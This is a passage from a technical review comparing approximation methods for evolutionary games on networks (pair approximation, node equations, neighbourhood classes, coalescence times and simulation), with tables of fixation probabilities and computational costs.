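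In Lamberson's equations, clustering lowers the number of providers. Simulations with 1,000 players showed the same effect when C rose from 0.008 to 0.118. In a second example, players adopt a technology if at least four of their ten neighbours use it. Without clustering, the equations predict that everyone ends up with the same technology, but at high C both technologies can survive in separate areas.

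Lamberson tested this second prediction on a ring with k = 10 and C = 2/3. Both technologies did survive, but the predicted shares were less accurate than on random graphs, particularly when many players used the technology at first. Lamberson points out that a ring also differs from a random graph in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of triangles.

The closure itself may contribute to the error, because Lamberson uses the Kirkwood formula without rescaling it. With the frequencies from the first example, the formula gives the third member of a triangle containing a provider and a non-provider a 34% chance of being a provider and a 45% chance of being a non-provider, which add up to only 79%. The missing 21% is weighted by C, so it matters little at C = 0.118 but could matter a lot at C = 2/3.

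### Equations for individual nodes

A single clustering coefficient cannot describe a graph where some players belong to many triangles and others to none. Overton and colleagues therefore give each node its own probability of being an A-player. They developed several versions of this method and tested them on fixation probabilities under birth-death updating. Most of these tests involved no game, only a fitness of 1.2 for A-players and 1 for B-players.

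The simplest version by Overton and colleagues has one equation per node and calculates fitness from the nodes' individual probabilities, ignoring correlations between them. It is exact without selection. With selection, its fixation probabilities fall towards zero as the population grows, so they multiply these probabilities by a factor that makes the result exact on a complete graph.

The next version adds an equation for every linked pair, with the Kirkwood formula for triangles and the usual closure for open triples. Epidemiologists use this combination successfully, but here it gave a fixation probability of 1 for the fitter type on every random graph, lattice and star tested. Overton and colleagues are not certain why, but they suspect correlation across the whole graph, since every run ends with all players of the same type.

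Epidemics can be an easier case for pair closures. Pellis and colleagues prove that the closure for open triples is exact on trees for a class of epidemics in which infected individuals never become susceptible again, provided the starting state is known. The proof does not cover players who copy each other, because they can return to an earlier strategy.

The last version uses the Kirkwood formula for all triples, including open ones, and tracks every pair of nodes, linked or not. The table compares three versions with 10,000 simulation runs per case, each starting from one A-player.

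| Graph and starting position | Simulation | Scaled node equations | Linked pairs only | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular, 50 nodes, k = 5 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Scale-free, 50 nodes, start at degree 2 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Karate club, 34 nodes, start at degree 16 | 0.045 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.046 |
| Square lattice, 49 nodes, start at degree 4 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.06 |
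| Star, 49 nodes, start at a leaf | 0.31 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |

The good results on the random regular graph are weak evidence for the scaled equations. When fitness is constant and all degrees are equal, the fitter player has the same 1.2 to 1 advantage on every link between players of different types. The fixation probability is then the same as on a complete graph, where the scaling is exact by construction.

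Following all pairs works reasonably well on random graphs and on the karate club, but gives less than half the correct value on the square lattice. Overton and colleagues attribute this to the lattice's many cycles of length four, which a closure for triples does not capture. Even on random graphs, the method starts to predict that fixation is certain once the fitness advantage reaches about 50%. It is most reliable at the start of a run, when it was very accurate on every graph they tested, including large stars.

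They also applied it to the Hawk-Dove game, in which two aggressive players risk an injury and two peaceful ones share. It predicted the number of aggressive players reasonably well when the loss from an injury was 1.5 times the value of the prize, but poorly when the loss was four times as much.

### Equations for whole neighbourhoods

Another approach does not track individual nodes but keeps more information about their neighbours. Hadjichrysanthou, Broom and Kiss (2012), in *Approximating evolutionary dynamics on networks using a neighbourhood configuration model*, sort players by their own strategy and by how many A-players and B-players they have as neighbours. The idea comes from "effective degree" models of epidemics. If the highest degree is D, there are D(D + 3) classes, or 130 for D = 10. When everyone has four neighbours, there are only ten.

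A player changes class when it switches strategy or when one of its neighbours does. The model calculates the first kind of change from the player's actual neighbourhood. For the second kind, it treats the players next to the one that switched as if they were at the ends of randomly chosen links of the right type. The approximation therefore begins one step further from the player than in the pair approximation, which treats the player's own neighbours as independent.

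Hadjichrysanthou and colleagues tested the model on the Hawk-Dove game with 400 players, where less fit players were more likely to die and the offspring of a random neighbour replaced them. The model's predictions closely matched simulations on random regular, random and scale-free graphs. The improvement over the pair approximation was clearest on graphs with low or unequal degrees, and both methods were accurate when the average degree was high. Having fewer neighbours moved the equilibrium away from one half, as in Morita's formula. None of the graphs was designed to have many triangles, so the tests do not show how accurate the model is on clustered graphs.

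Pairwise comparison needs more information, because the chance of copying depends on the neighbour's payoff as well as the player's own. Wang, Li and Wang (2023), in *High-Accuracy Approximation of Evolutionary Pairwise Games on Complex Networks*, use the same kind of classes and estimate neighbours' payoffs from class averages. Equations of this type, which include the public goods equations of Takiguchi and Nemoto, are called approximate master equations.

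Wang, Li and Wang compared their equations with simulations of 10,000 players. On rings where every player has the same degree, the equations were clearly more accurate than the pair approximation, which usually predicted too much cooperation. In the snowdrift game, the equations also reproduced cases that the pair approximation missed, where the ring lowers cooperation below its level in an unstructured population. If these rings link each player to the nearest others, as rings usually do, they contain many triangles. The equations ignore triangles, so their accuracy suggests that the pair approximation's larger error on rings came from its treatment of neighbourhoods.

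On scale-free graphs the master equations predicted too little cooperation, because they do not capture the larger clusters that protect the cooperators inside them. They did describe how cooperation develops over time. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.4 and an average degree of 4, cooperation first fell for about ten generations and then slowly rose until almost everyone cooperated. Players with many neighbours cooperated most throughout. The master equations reproduced this pattern, but the pair approximation did not.

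With k = 4, the ten classes describe a player and its four neighbours, the same sites that a five-site cluster approximation covers on a graph without triangles. Vukov and colleagues found that their five-site version wrongly predicts that cooperators survive as noise disappears, and the master equations may share this error.

### Exact calculation and simulation

The next table shows what each method has to keep track of for 10,000 players who all have four neighbours.

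| Method | What it follows | Number of variables | Treatment of triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair approximation | Frequencies of players and pairs | 2 | Ignores them |
| Morita's correction | The same | 2 | Uses the average C |
| Neighbourhood classes | Players sorted by their own and their neighbours' strategies | 10 | Ignores them |
| Node equations for all pairs | Every player and every pair | About 50 million | Approximates each one |
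| Coalescence times | Expected time to a common ancestor for every pair | About 50 million | Exact |
| Simulation | Every player's current strategy | 10,000 | Exact |

The published tests use different games, update rules and graphs, so they cannot be used to rank the methods by accuracy. Following all pairs approximately takes about as many variables as calculating coalescence times exactly, so the approximation is worth using only when selection is too strong for the exact theory or when how a run develops over time matters.

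For the donation game on a regular graph, the exact threshold is a short formula that doesn't require solving for coalescence times. On irregular graphs, solving for them takes a lot of computation. In their review, Wang and colleagues describe the calculation as a problem with an N² × N² matrix. They report that a laptop runs out of memory at around 1,000 nodes, well below the largest published case of about 5,000. A full matrix for 1,000 nodes would have 10¹² entries, but on a sparse graph almost all are zero, because one step of ancestry connects each pair to only a few others. This probably explains how Allen and colleagues could solve the equations for 2,000 nodes on a laptop.

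Analyzing games whose payoffs depend on combinations of strategies can require the joint ancestry of three players. A graph of 1,000 nodes has about 500,000 pairs but 166 million triples, so an exact weak-selection analysis of Morita's coexistence game on an irregular graph would take far more computation than the same analysis of the donation game.

Simulation can handle far larger populations, with any update rule and selection strength. Under strong selection, a single long run of a large population often gives a good estimate of the long-run share of cooperators. The effect of weak selection is harder to measure. In the earlier example, where selection raised a cooperator's fixation probability from 0.1% to 0.105%, reducing the statistical error to a third of this difference would take about 3.6 million runs.
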